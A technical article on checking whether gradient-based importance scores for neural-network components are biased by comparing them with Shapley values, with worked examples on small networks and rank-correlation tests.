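# Using Shapley values to check whether importance scores for neural-network components are biased

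## Component importance scores and the Shapley value

Researchers who study a trained neural network usually divide it into components, which are parts they can remove and score. A component may be a single neuron, a filter (a unit in an image network that responds to one visual pattern), an attention head (a unit in a language model that carries information from one word to another), an expert (one of several parallel blocks that some language models select from for each word) or a whole layer. An importance score is a number that expresses how much a component matters to the network's output or performance. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call assigning these scores component attribution, and they let the researcher choose how finely to divide the network.

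People use the resulting ranking for different purposes, including pruning and repair. Pruning removes the lowest-ranked components so that the network takes less memory and runs faster. In *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020) describe the usual routine: train a large network, rank the units of a layer, remove the lowest-ranked ones, and fine-tune the rest to recover lost accuracy. When there is too little data for fine-tuning, the ranking has to be right the first time. Repair targets components that do harm. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) looked for the filters responsible for a face classifier's errors on Black women and switched them off, without retraining.

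Researchers interpreting a network start with the highest-ranked neurons, since they can't study tens of thousands one by one. A bad ranking is arguably most dangerous in interpretation, because no drop in accuracy reveals it. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that importance scores serve as evidence for claims about circuits, the subnetworks that supposedly carry out a behavior. A systematic error in the scores can therefore lead to a wrong account of the mechanism.

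Most scores in use are gradient-based approximations that take little compute. One can check whether such a score is biased by computing a slower, better-founded score for the same components and comparing the two rankings. The slower score is usually the Shapley value, which averages a component's effect over all combinations of the other components.

### From a trained network to a cooperative game

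Ablation means removing a component's contribution while the rest of the network runs as usual. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with the value it takes on another input. The weights stay fixed. Ghorbani and Zou rule out even light retraining after each ablation because it would take far too much computation.

Ablation experiments can remove several components at once, which allows us to analyze them with game theory. A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a rule v that assigns a number to every subset of them. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, working with data from yeast mutants and lesioned worms, observed in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) that a series of experiments with combined lesions already has this form. For a network, the players are the components.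 A coalition S is the set of components left intact while all the others are ablated, and v(S) is the network's resulting performance. Thus v(N) is the performance of the intact network, and v(∅) is its performance with every component ablated.

The definition of v depends on the researcher's choices, including which components are the players and what value replaces an absent player's output, so different choices give different games. Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2018), in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies*, require only that the players do not overlap. They mostly use the neurons of one layer, but they also sketch a game between layers, in which extra connections carry the signal past missing layers. Ghorbani and Zou replace an absent filter's output with its mean, because zeros would disturb the statistics of the signal that later layers receive. *AtP* (2024), a study of large language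 models, allows only replacement activations that the component takes on some second input, which excludes zeros and means.

The performance metric matters at least as much. It can be accuracy, loss, the share of zebras that the network recognizes, or the success rate of an attacker, and a component that matters for one metric may hardly matter for another. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier from 2015, once for accuracy and once for how well an adversarial attack succeeded, minus the accuracy on clean images. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.3, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Game theorists set v(∅) = 0, but a fully ablated classifier still gets some answers right by chance, so Stier and colleagues subtract the score of the empty network: v(S) = m(S) − m(∅), where m is the raw metric.

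### The Shapley formula

The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in performance when i joins. It usually depends on which components are there already, and the Shapley value deals with this by averaging. In its ordering form:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orderings π of [ v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π)) ]

Here Pᵢ(π) is the set of components that come before i in the ordering π. The Shapley value of i is the change in performance when i is restored, averaged over all n! orders in which the components can be restored one at a time, starting with all of them ablated.

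Many orderings put the same set of components ahead of i. Grouping them gives the subset form:

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorials count the orderings in which exactly the members of S precede i. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways before i, and the remaining components in (n − |S| − 1)! ways after it. Every coalition size therefore gets the same total weight, 1/n. For example, the case in which i joins all the other components has weight 1/n, as does the case in which i works alone.

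Suppose a network with two components, A and B, answers yes-or-no questions. With both ablated, it guesses and is right 50% of the time. Its accuracy is 70% with only A intact, 60% with only B, and 90% with both. Subtracting the 50-point baseline gives v(∅) = 0, v({A}) = 20, v({B}) = 10 and v({A, B}) = 40. If A is restored first, A adds 20 points and B then adds 20. If B is restored first, B adds 10 and A then adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives φ_A = (20 + 30)/2 = 25 and φ_B = (20 + 10)/2 = 15. The subset form gives the same result, since both of its weights equal 1/2 when n = 2. Together the components add 10 points more than the sum of their separate gains, and the Shapley value splits that surplus evenly.

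### Four axioms and a uniqueness theorem

Averaging over orders is one rule among many conceivable ones. The case for it rests on four conditions, which read as follows for components:

- Efficiency: the values of all components add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole gap between the intact network and the fully ablated one.
- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
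- Null player: a component that never changes performance, whichever others are intact, gets zero. A neuron whose weights are all zero is an example.
- Additivity: if the metric is a sum of two metrics, each component's value is the sum of its values for the two. A researcher can therefore score components on one test image at a time and add up the results.

In its modern form, the theorem states that the Shapley value is the only rule that assigns one number to each player and satisfies all four conditions (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022, *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*). Lloyd Shapley's own list had three axioms because he included the null-player condition in efficiency (*Shapley value*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

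Two technical doubts about applying the theorem to networks turn out to be harmless. Stier and colleagues worried that accuracy is not superadditive, since two groups of components may achieve less together than the sum of what they achieve separately. Shapley's original proof excluded such games, but later proofs dropped the restriction. The other doubt is that additivity relates a game to other games, while the researcher has just one network. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough to impose the axioms on that one game together with its subgames (the games that remain when only some components may take part) and their sums and differences.

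Researchers treat the Shapley value as a gold standard for credit assignment because this theorem shows that it is the only method that satisfies the axioms. The theorem does not establish whether the axioms suit a given purpose.

The single-ablation effect, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), is the loss in performance when one component is removed and all the others stay. It satisfies symmetry, the null-player condition and additivity, and fails only efficiency. In the example above, the effects are 30 for A and 20 for B, which add up to 50, although there are only 40 points to divide. This is a serious defect if the goal is to divide a network's performance among its parts. But 30 is exactly how much performance drops when only A is removed, and A's Shapley value of 25 gets that loss wrong.

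Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, lists the assumptions it inherits from earlier game theory, including that the value function represents the game adequately. For a network, this means that v(S) has to capture everything that matters about S, even when S contains so few components that the network never operates in anything like that state.

### The cheap scores and what they cost

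A forward pass runs the network on an input. A backward pass works back from the output to compute gradients, the rates at which the loss or another metric changes as each activation changes slightly. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, and the scores that take little compute are based on these gradients. In the table, a is a component's activation, a′ is its activation on a second, contrasting input, L is the loss, and M is any metric of the output.

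| Score | Formula for one component | Passes for n components on one input |
|---|---|---|
| Single-ablation effect | v(N) − v(N∖{i}) | n + 1 forward |
| Gradient norm | ‖∂L/∂a‖₁ | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times activation (Taylor score) | absolute value of a · ∂L/∂a | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching | (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Exact Shapley value | marginal contribution averaged over all orderings | 2ⁿ forward |

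Ancona and colleagues list the gradient norm (which they call "sensitivity") and the Taylor score as standard pruning criteria, each averaged over a dataset. The Taylor score is still used, for example in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026), which applies a version of it to attention heads after every round of training. Attribution patching gets a′ from the second forward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the method to the connections between components, again scoring all of them with three passes in total.

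When a′ is zero, attribution patching gives the Taylor score, up to sign. Both methods linearly extrapolate from the gradient to estimate the effect of fully replacing the activation, so both estimate a single-ablation effect. The gradient norm instead measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the activation. An activation that is always near zero can have a large gradient even though removing it would change almost nothing.

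A gradient score can thus differ from the Shapley value for two reasons. First, it may misjudge the single-ablation effect, because the estimate is linear while the network's response to a full replacement is curved. Zhang and Wang trace most of this error to the layers downstream of the component. Second, even a perfect estimate of the single-ablation effect would leave out interactions, because that effect is only one of the marginal contributions in the Shapley average. Its weight is 1/n, which is less than 1% for 144 attention heads.

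A third kind of disagreement comes from differences in sign and is unrelated to approximation. The gradient norm and the Taylor score are never negative, while a component that degrades the network can have a negative Shapley value. Ancona and colleagues consider this an advantage of the Shapley value, because a pruner should remove harmful units first. The Taylor score may rank a strongly harmful unit near the top.

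Zhang and Wang use the term "gold-standard" only for activation patching, which measures the single-ablation effect using a replacement value from another input. Much of the work on language models follows them, so its reference score is one of the scores being checked in work that uses Shapley values as the reference.

Gradients are attractive because they require far fewer passes through the model than ablations. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads. Ablating them one at a time takes 145 forward passes per prompt, while attribution patching takes three passes. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains that the number of passes grows with prompts times components for activation patching, but only with prompts for attribution patching. The difference is therefore greater in larger models, and *AtP* considers models with billions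 of candidate nodes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, accordingly treats gradient scores as a first ranking, which researchers then check by intervening on the components it picks out.

Exact Shapley values take far more computation because they require v(S) for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions of n components. There are 1,024 coalitions for 10 components, about a million for 20, and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the heads of GPT-2 small. Testing a billion coalitions per second, a machine would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years for those heads. Orderings are more numerous than coalitions, with 3,628,800 for 10 components, but they all use the same 1,024 coalition values. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 to 20 units. Exact values are therefore feasible for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, which have 4,096 coalitions. For anything much larger, researchers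 estimate the values from a random sample of orderings.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Bias here mainly means that a score systematically over- or under-credits some kind of component, such as late layers or redundant heads, relative to a reference score. Suppose that components A and B each supply the same 40 points of accuracy, so that either alone suffices, and that C adds 5 points of its own. The Shapley values are 20, 20 and 5. The single-ablation effects are 0, 0 and 5, because when either A or B is removed, the other still supplies the 40 points. Ranking by single ablation therefore puts C first. The same error will occur wherever components duplicate each other, and more test data would not correct it.

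Bias has a different meaning in statistics, where an estimator is biased if its expected value differs from the quantity it estimates. Averaging a component's marginal contributions over randomly drawn orderings gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, though the estimate can be noisy when the sample is small. A slightly biased estimator can be preferable if its estimates vary less. Rozemberczki and colleagues report that a popular regression method for approximating Shapley values is slightly biased but varies much less from sample to sample than its unbiased counterpart.

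Fakhar and Hilgetag use both meanings in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022). They evolved a network of 19 neurons to play the arcade game Space Invaders, and it averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They then ablated its neurons and connections singly and in combination. From the combined ablations they estimated Shapley values, using 1,000 sampled orderings and what they correctly call an "unbiased estimator". They concluded that the single ablations gave "biased results". The clearest case was neuron 0, which had the highest Shapley value even though removing it alone did almost no harm.

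The explanation of the discrepancy is convincing as far as it goes. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action", and a connection from the neuron to itself suppresses its output. Cutting that connection lets the output dominate, so the player freezes and the score collapses. Removing the whole neuron also removes the output, so ablating single neurons misses this effect. Still, deleting neuron 0 from the working network would not hurt performance, as single ablation indicated. Single ablation is biased relative to the Shapley value, but that verdict carries over to another question only if the Shapley value is the right reference for that question.

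A gradient score can be biased in the first sense even though it involves no sampling of coalitions. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching with exact single ablations and found that on a given prompt the errors of many components share one sign. An equal shift for every component would not change a ranking by signed score, but they also found that errors concentrate in a few components and recur there from prompt to prompt. Averaging over prompts does not remove such errors, so they can permanently change a component's rank.

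### From Shapley to Neuron Shapley

Shapley devised his value to measure what taking part in a game is worth to each player. By 1967 he was applying it to ownership, production and exchange. He described it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) as an "unbiased measure" of a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition.

The use of Shapley values for networks came from the study of lesions. Biologists had long inferred what a gene or brain region does by knocking it out, but they often saw little change because duplicates and alternative pathways took over. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which computes Shapley values from experiments with several lesions at once. A year later, Kaufman and colleagues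 applied it to older data on the worm *C. elegans*, from experiments that used lasers to destroy various combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons. The full game has 256 coalitions, of which the experimenters had measured 31. A regression model predicted the other 225, and it explained 65% to 80% of the variance in tests on held-out measurements. The ASE pair was the most important for finding every attractant, as the original experimenters had concluded. The ASH pair had a negative value, which fits later evidence that it helps the worm avoid toxins. Because nearly nine-tenths of the game was predicted rather than measured, the finer differences between the remaining pairs are less reliable.

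This work included artificial networks from the start because experiments on them require no breeding or surgery. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extended the method to networks of up to 100 elements that steer simulated agents in search of food. Stier and colleagues used Shapley values in 2018 to choose which neurons to prune. In 2020, Ancona and colleagues compared Shapley values with the gradient scores then common in pruning. That year, the calculation was also extended to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3. The number of possible coalitions of these filters has more than 5,000 digits, so Ghorbani and Zou used a sampling method that concentrates on the highest-ranking units.

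In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) extended the lesion tradition to the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model from 2023. They also compared a quick-to-compute score, the average size of a neuron's weights, with the Shapley value in small networks trained to read handwritten digits. In networks of up to about 50 hidden neurons, trained without any penalty on large weights, the two had almost no correlation. When training included such a penalty, especially the kind that drives many weights to zero, the correlation was high at every network size they tried.

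## A four-unit network in which every score can be computed exactly

In a large network, a gradient score may disagree with the Shapley values only because sampling noise has distorted them. Ancona and colleagues built a network so small that one can work out every score on paper, without sampling, and used it to show how common pruning scores fail.

The network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the larger one. Its single hidden layer has four units, each of which applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Including the weight with which each unit feeds into the output, the units contribute:

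- A = 0.5 · relu(x₂ − x₁)
- B = 0.5 · relu(x₁ − x₂)
- C = 0.5 · relu(x₁ + x₂)
- D = 0, because its output weight is zero

The output is the sum of these contributions. It equals the larger input, because half the sum of two positive numbers plus half the distance between them is the larger number. For inputs 3 and 8, A contributes 2.5, B contributes 0 and C contributes 5.5, for a total of 8. In what follows, both inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 10, the loss is the squared error, and ablation sets a unit's contribution to zero.

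### Shapley values and single ablations

The intact network is always right, so its output equals the target y = A + B + C. If we remove a set R of units, the output falls short by exactly what those units would have contributed. The expected loss is therefore

loss after removing R = E[(Σ over i in R of aᵢ)²]

where aᵢ is the contribution of unit i and E is the average over inputs. Expanding the square gives a term E[aᵢ²] for each missing unit and a term 2E[aᵢaⱼ] for each missing pair. For this network, E[A²] = E[B²] = 2.08, E[C²] = 29.17 and E[AC] = E[BC] = 4.17. The product AB is always zero because A and B are never active together.

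Let v(S) be the amount by which coalition S lowers the loss, starting from 50 with every unit ablated. The Shapley values follow without any enumeration. Restoring unit i always removes its own term E[aᵢ²]. A pair's term disappears as soon as one of the two units returns, and each of them returns first in half of all orderings. Each therefore gets half the term, and the total for unit i is

φᵢ = E[aᵢ²] + Σ over j ≠ i of E[aᵢaⱼ] = E[aᵢ · y]

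The Shapley value of a unit is thus the average of its contribution times the full output. This gives 6.25 for A, 6.25 for B, 37.5 for C and 0 for D, which add up to 50. The coalition values confirm the result (D makes no difference to any of them):

| Units left intact | Expected loss | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | 39.58 | 10.42 |
| A and B | 29.17 | 20.83 |
| C alone | 4.17 | 45.83 |
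| C with either A or B | 2.08 | 47.92 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 50 |

Unit A adds 10.42 if it returns before C and 2.08 if it returns after C, regardless of when B returns. The average is 6.25. Unit C adds 45.83 if it returns before both A and B, 37.5 if it returns between them, and 29.17 if it returns after both. These three cases are equally likely, so the average is 37.5.

The single-ablation effect of a unit is E[aᵢ²], which is 2.08 for A and B, 29.17 for C and 0 for D. These effects add up to 33.33, leaving 16.67 of the 50 unassigned. The remainder comes from two pair terms, 8.33 for A with C and 8.33 for B with C, which never appear when only one unit is ablated. C is 14 times as important as A by single ablation, but 6 times as important by Shapley value. Both rankings have C first, A and B tied, and D last, so their rank correlation is 1.

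The interaction between A and C comes entirely from the loss. The network adds their contributions, but the loss squares the error, so one large error raises the loss more than two small ones. If the metric were the average output instead, each unit's Shapley value and its single-ablation effect would both equal its mean contribution: 0.83 for A and B, 5 for C and 0 for D.

### Why the gradient scores are all zero

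For one input, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the network's output is twice the error. Backpropagation multiplies this derivative by a unit's output weight to get the unit's gradient. The trained network makes no error on any input, so every gradient is zero, and the gradient norm and gradient times activation are therefore zero for all four units. C, which supplies three quarters of the performance, gets the same scores as the useless D.

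The rank correlation with the Shapley values is undefined here, because Spearman's formula divides by the spread of each ranking, and a ranking in which every unit ties has zero spread. Reporting a correlation of 0 would be a mistake, because it would suggest that the score ranks the units in an order unrelated to the true one.

This failure is called saturation. The loss is at its minimum, so small changes in a unit have no first-order effect on it, but removing the unit increases it substantially. The second derivative of the loss with respect to each contribution aᵢ is 2, so a second-order estimate of the effect of removal is aᵢ², which averages to the exact single-ablation effect.

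Few real networks have exactly zero error, but when the error is small, the scores can depend on which inputs it occurs on. Suppose that the output is too high by the same tiny amount on every input. Gradient times activation is then proportional to the units' mean contributions and ranks them correctly, while the gradient norm still gives C and A the same score. Now suppose that the network errs only when x₁ is larger than x₂. A outputs zero on exactly those inputs, so gradient times activation gives it a score of zero, while B gets a positive score. A and B are equally important, and their scores differ only because of where the remaining errors are. Classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss have a similar problem on examples that they classify correctly with near certainty, because the gradient there is also close to zero.

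Differentiating the output instead of the loss avoids saturation. The output rises one for one with each unit's contribution, so gradient times activation gives the units' mean contributions, which are 0.83, 0.83, 5 and 0. These equal the Shapley values when the output is the metric.

Two other scores need no gradients, and they fail for different reasons. The weight norm adds up the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights. It is 2 for A, B and C. For D it can be anything, because D is useless due to its zero outgoing weight, whatever its incoming weights are. If the absolute values of D's incoming weights add up to more than 2, the weight norm ranks D first. Using outgoing weights instead would give D a score of 0 but would still leave A, B and C tied at 0.5. Both norms also depend on how a unit's weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its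 outgoing weight by ten doesn't change the network's behavior, but it changes either norm tenfold.

Activation frequency, the share of inputs on which a unit is active, is 50% for A and B and 100% for C, which is the right order. But if D's incoming weights are positive, D is also active on every input and ties with C for first place.

| Unit | Shapley value | Single-ablation effect | Gradient norm of the loss | Gradient times activation | Incoming weight norm | Activation frequency |
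|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.25 | 2.08 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| B | 6.25 | 2.08 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| C | 37.5 | 29.17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | arbitrary | arbitrary |

The example is deliberately extreme, and it doesn't show how often such failures matter in practice. To study that, Ancona and colleagues ran pruning experiments on convolutional networks.

### Integrating the gradient

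The gradient is uninformative at the trained network, but it is informative almost everywhere else. Suppose that we multiply the contributions of all the units by a common factor t and raise t from 0 to 1. At strength t the output is t·y, and the loss is (1 − t)²y². The rate at which unit i lowers the loss is its contribution times the negative gradient, or 2(1 − t) · aᵢ · y. Adding this up along the way gives

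∫₀¹ 2(1 − t) · aᵢ · y dt = aᵢ · y

The average over inputs is E[aᵢ · y], which equals the Shapley value. So the integrated score is 6.25 each for A and B, 37.5 for C and 0 for D.

This method, called integrated gradients, multiplies the change in each variable by the average gradient along a straight line from a baseline, here zero, to the variable's actual value. Researchers first used it on neural networks to score input features such as pixels, but it works equally well on hidden units. Neuron conductance, a related score for hidden units, instead follows the gradient as the network's inputs change.

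One usually approximates the integral by computing gradients at several values of t. In this network, t = 0.5 alone is enough, because the gradient falls linearly and its value there equals the average. Even at t = 0.99 the scores are in the right proportions, though only 2% of their proper size. Gradient times activation uses t = 1, the only point on the path where every score is zero and the ranking is lost.

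An endpoint gradient can also give scores that are too large. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm whose spending is the product of the amount it buys, the price and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by its derivative at the final values assigns 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5. Integrating the derivatives along the straight line from the initial to the final values gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

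### Why the integral equals the Shapley value

The Shapley value has an integral form of its own, due to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. He extended the value function from coalitions to probabilities. If each player i joins independently with probability zᵢ, the expected value of the resulting coalition is

F(z₁, …, zₙ) = Σ over S ⊆ N of [ Π over i in S of zᵢ · Π over i not in S of (1 − zᵢ) ] · v(S)

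This function is called the multilinear extension, because it is linear in each zᵢ when the others are fixed. At the corners of the unit cube, where every zᵢ is 0 or 1, it equals v. Owen's theorem, as stated in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂zᵢ (t, …, t) dt

The derivative at (t, …, t) is player i's expected marginal contribution when every other player joins with probability t. A particular coalition of s other players then has probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. Integrating this over t gives s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, that coalition's weight in the subset form of the Shapley value.

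Integrated gradients follow the same diagonal but use the scaled network, in which every unit is present at strength t, instead of Owen's extension, in which each unit is fully present with probability t and otherwise absent. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023) explains that the method is known in game theory as the Aumann-Shapley value and that it depends on the function all along the diagonal, while the Shapley value depends only on the corners.

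For the four-unit network, we can write both functions out. If unit i has strength zᵢ, the expected loss of the scaled network is

Σ over i of (1 − zᵢ)² E[aᵢ²] + 2 Σ over pairs of (1 − zᵢ)(1 − zⱼ) E[aᵢaⱼ]

If zᵢ is instead the probability that unit i is present, the expected loss is the same except that (1 − zᵢ)² becomes (1 − zᵢ). This changes only the single-unit terms, not the pair terms. Both versions of a single-unit term fall from E[aᵢ²] to 0 as zᵢ rises from 0 to 1, so they give the unit the same total credit.

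For unit A, the derivative along the diagonal is 10.42 − 8.33t in Owen's extension and 12.5(1 − t) in the scaled network. Both average to A's Shapley value, 6.25, between t = 0 and t = 1. At t = 1, Owen's derivative is 2.08, which is A's single-ablation effect, and the scaled network's is 0, which is A's gradient-times-activation score.

Sun and Sundararajan proved that the Aumann-Shapley value agrees with the average over orderings for every pair of starting and end points if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear part and an additive part whose terms each depend on one variable. A squared error on a plain sum of units has this form.

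The Aumann-Shapley value is also a limit of ordinary Shapley values. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains that if each unit is cut into k slices and each slice is treated as a player, the Shapley values converge to the Aumann-Shapley value as k grows, provided the game is sufficiently smooth. In the four-unit network, slicing doesn't change a unit's total Shapley value, and the slices of A add up to 6.25 for every k. With single ablation, however, the total depends on k. Removing one slice of A has an effect of 2.08/k², so the effects of all k slices add up to 2.08/k, which approaches zero as k grows. Gradient times activation is in effect single ablation with infinitely thin slices, which is why it gives A a score of zero.

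### When the agreement breaks

If another nonlinear layer follows the units, the value along the diagonal may no longer have the right form. Suppose two units P and Q, with strengths p and q, feed a layer that computes min(2p + q, 1). One later ReLU is enough to produce such a cap. Q also adds 0.1·q directly to the output, and the output is the metric. P alone yields 1, Q alone yields 1.1 and the two together yield 1.1, so the Shapley values are 0.5 for P and 0.6 for Q. Along the diagonal, where p = q = t, the sum 2p + q equals 3t and reaches the cap at t = 1/3. P has then contributed twice as much to the sum as Q. Integrated gradients therefore give P 0.67 and Q 0.43, which reverses the Shapley ranking.

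Which ranking is right depends on the question. Either unit can fill the cap on its own, so the faster rise that P causes at partial strength doesn't matter to someone who plans to switch units fully on or off. The Shapley value is the better reference score here because, like ablation, it treats each unit as either in or out. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) make the corresponding distinction in game theory in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*: the Shapley value is for games with discrete moves, and the Aumann-Shapley value is for games with a continuum of tiny moves.

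If the later layers use ReLUs without bias terms and the metric is the output, integrated gradients equal gradient times activation, because scaling all the units of one layer by t scales the output by t and leaves the gradient unchanged. These scores can still differ from the Shapley values, because ablating a single unit can switch a later ReLU on or off. For an output of relu(2p − q) with p = q = 1, integrated gradients give 2 for P and −1 for Q, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5.

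Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree when components in several layers are scored at once, even without further nonlinearities. If unit U feeds two later units V and W, whose contributions are added, a squared error contains a term proportional to u²vw, where u, v and w are the units' strengths. The term is zero if any of the three units is removed, so the Shapley value gives each a third of it. Integrated gradients give U half and the others a quarter each, because u is squared. Components in early layers that feed many later ones may therefore get more credit from integrated gradients than from the Shapley value.

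The two methods can agree even outside Sun and Sundararajan's class if the baseline and the target are fixed, as they are when one scores a given network on a given input. Hama and colleagues showed that they agree on any product in which every variable enters through the same function, such as cos(z₁)·cos(z₂), and on sums of such products. They concede that these interactions are "still quite special", since swapping the variables must leave each of them unchanged. The term u²vw does not qualify, because swapping u and v changes it.

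There is little evidence here on the size of the gap in trained networks. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) reports a test on input features. The researchers fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 simulated examples of an additive function of five variables, for which the two methods agree exactly. At 100 randomly chosen points, the methods differed on the fitted networks, but the paper describes the differences as not substantial. This suggests that small departures from additivity cause little disagreement, but the test was very easy because the function to be learned contained no interactions.

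Merrill and colleagues point out that integrated gradients do not apply to piecewise constant functions. Accuracy is piecewise constant because it changes only when a prediction flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Shapley values can be computed directly from accuracy, but any gradient score needs a smooth substitute such as the loss.

### The choice of baseline

Merrill and colleagues criticize the Shapley value because it requires a choice among possible games, whereas the Aumann-Shapley value between two given points is unique. But researchers still have to choose the starting point, and zero is only one option. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) accordingly list the value function, the reference point and the path among the choices a study should report.

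*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, which applied integrated gradients to hidden activations, argues for the straight path. It argues that a hidden layer has no natural coordinate axes, so an attribution method should behave consistently when the axes are rotated, and that only the straight path does. The post considers zero and the mean activation as baselines but finds no principled way to choose between them. A commenter doubted that the gradient near the baseline should matter. In the four-unit network that gradient matters a lot, because three quarters of the integrated credit comes from the first half of the path, where the output is less than half of what it should be. Nearly the same complaint applies to the Shapley value, because two thirds of A's credit comes from the half of Owen's integral in which the other units are more likely to be absent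 than present.

Replacing absent units with their means instead of zeros makes the fully ablated network always output the average answer, 6.67, and lowers its loss from 50 to 5.56. A unit's Shapley value becomes the covariance between its contribution and the output, which is 0.69 for A and B, 4.17 for C and 0 for D. Integrated gradients from the mean baseline again match these values exactly, and C is still 6 times as important as A. The single-ablation effects are now 1.39 for A and B and 4.17 for C. Single ablation therefore gives A twice its Shapley value, compared with a third when zeros were used, so the direction of the bias depends on what replaces an absent unit.

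## Rank correlation as a test for bias, worked on eight components

The four-unit network was small enough to compare its scores one unit at a time. For a network with thousands of components, researchers usually reduce the comparison to a single rank correlation between the quick-to-compute score and the reference score. This number measures how well the two rankings agree overall, but it doesn't show whether the disagreements follow a pattern, which one must know to call a score biased.

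### Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients

Researchers compare ranks because the two scores often have different units. A Shapley value may be in percentage points of accuracy and a gradient norm in loss per unit of activation, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use methods that score a model's input features. All but one thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable. Most looked instead at whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and the signs of their scores.

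Spearman's coefficient uses the difference dᵢ between component i's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Because of the squares, one large displacement counts for more than several small ones. Kendall's coefficient uses pairs of components instead. A pair is concordant if both scores put the same component first, and discordant if they don't. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

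Both coefficients range from −1 to 1. Kendall's is easier to interpret, since τ = 0.5 means the two scores put 75% of the pairs in the same order.

These formulas assume no ties, but ties are common in networks because every permanently inactive neuron scores zero. For Spearman's coefficient, the usual remedy is to give tied components the average of the ranks they occupy and then compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. For Kendall's coefficient, the tau-b variant changes the denominator to √((P − T₁)(P − T₂)), where P is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second rankings.

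### Two scores with nearly the same coefficient

Suppose a network has four components in an early layer, E1 to E4, with Shapley values of 8, 6, 4 and 2, and four in a late layer, L1 to L4, with Shapley values of 7, 5, 3 and 1. A gradient score equals the Shapley value for early components but is three times the Shapley value for late ones. A second score is not biased toward either layer but contains random errors, and in one run it produces the noisy ranking below. "Places gained" is a component's Shapley rank minus its rank by the other score, so a positive number means the score ranks the component too high.

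| Component | Shapley value | Shapley rank | Gradient score | Gradient rank | Places gained | Noisy rank | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| E2 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 | −2 | 1 | +2 |
| E3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | −1 | 7 | −2 |
| E4 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 8 | −1 | 6 | +1 |
| L1 | 7 | 2 | 21 | 1 | +1 | 5 | −3 |
| L2 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 2 | +2 | 4 | 0 |
| L3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | +3 | 3 | +3 |
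| L4 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 7 | +1 | 8 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 30 for the gradient score, so ρ = 1 − 180/504 = 0.64. For the noisy score they add up to 28, so ρ = 0.67. Kendall's coefficient is τ = 0.5 for both scores, because each has 7 discordant pairs out of 28. The differences between the scores appear only when we look at the layers separately.

| | Gradient score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|
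| Spearman, all eight components | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Kendall, all eight components | 0.5 | 0.5 |
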